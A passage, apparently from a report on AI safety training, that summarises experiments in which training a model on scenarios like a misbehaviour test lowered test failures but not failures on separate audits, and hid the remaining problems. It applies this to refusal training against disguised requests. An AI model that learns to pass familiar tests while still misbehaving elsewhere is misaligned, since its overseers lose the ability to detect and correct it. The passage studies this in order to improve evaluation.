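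Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only to 15%. When they changed the training responses so that the assistant explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger version of this dataset, with 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. They warn that such training also makes the remaining problems harder to detect, because the original test no longer reveals them.

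A very different dataset worked better. In it, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, instead of facing one itself. With only 3 million tokens, this data matched the improvement from the 85-million-token dataset and did better on a broader assessment. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

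These experiments concern larger models and a different kind of failure, so their numbers do not apply to refusal training in small models. The same risk still exists there, because the procedure above uses test results to decide what to train on. If the developer of Model B collects disguised requests that all claim a research purpose, the model may learn to refuse those and still comply with requests framed as fiction. An audit that only labels answers safe or unsafe would also not distinguish the Anthropic team's first two datasets, since the assistant behaved well in both.

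Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as a specific jailbreak. For broader problems, the developer should set aside some tests that play no part in building or choosing the training data. For Model B, these tests should include several kinds of disguise that appear in neither the training data nor the tests used to choose it. For Model A, they should cover related subjects, such as eating disorders, as well as new self-harm requests. If results improve only on the familiar tests, the developer should broaden the data before adding more of the same kind.
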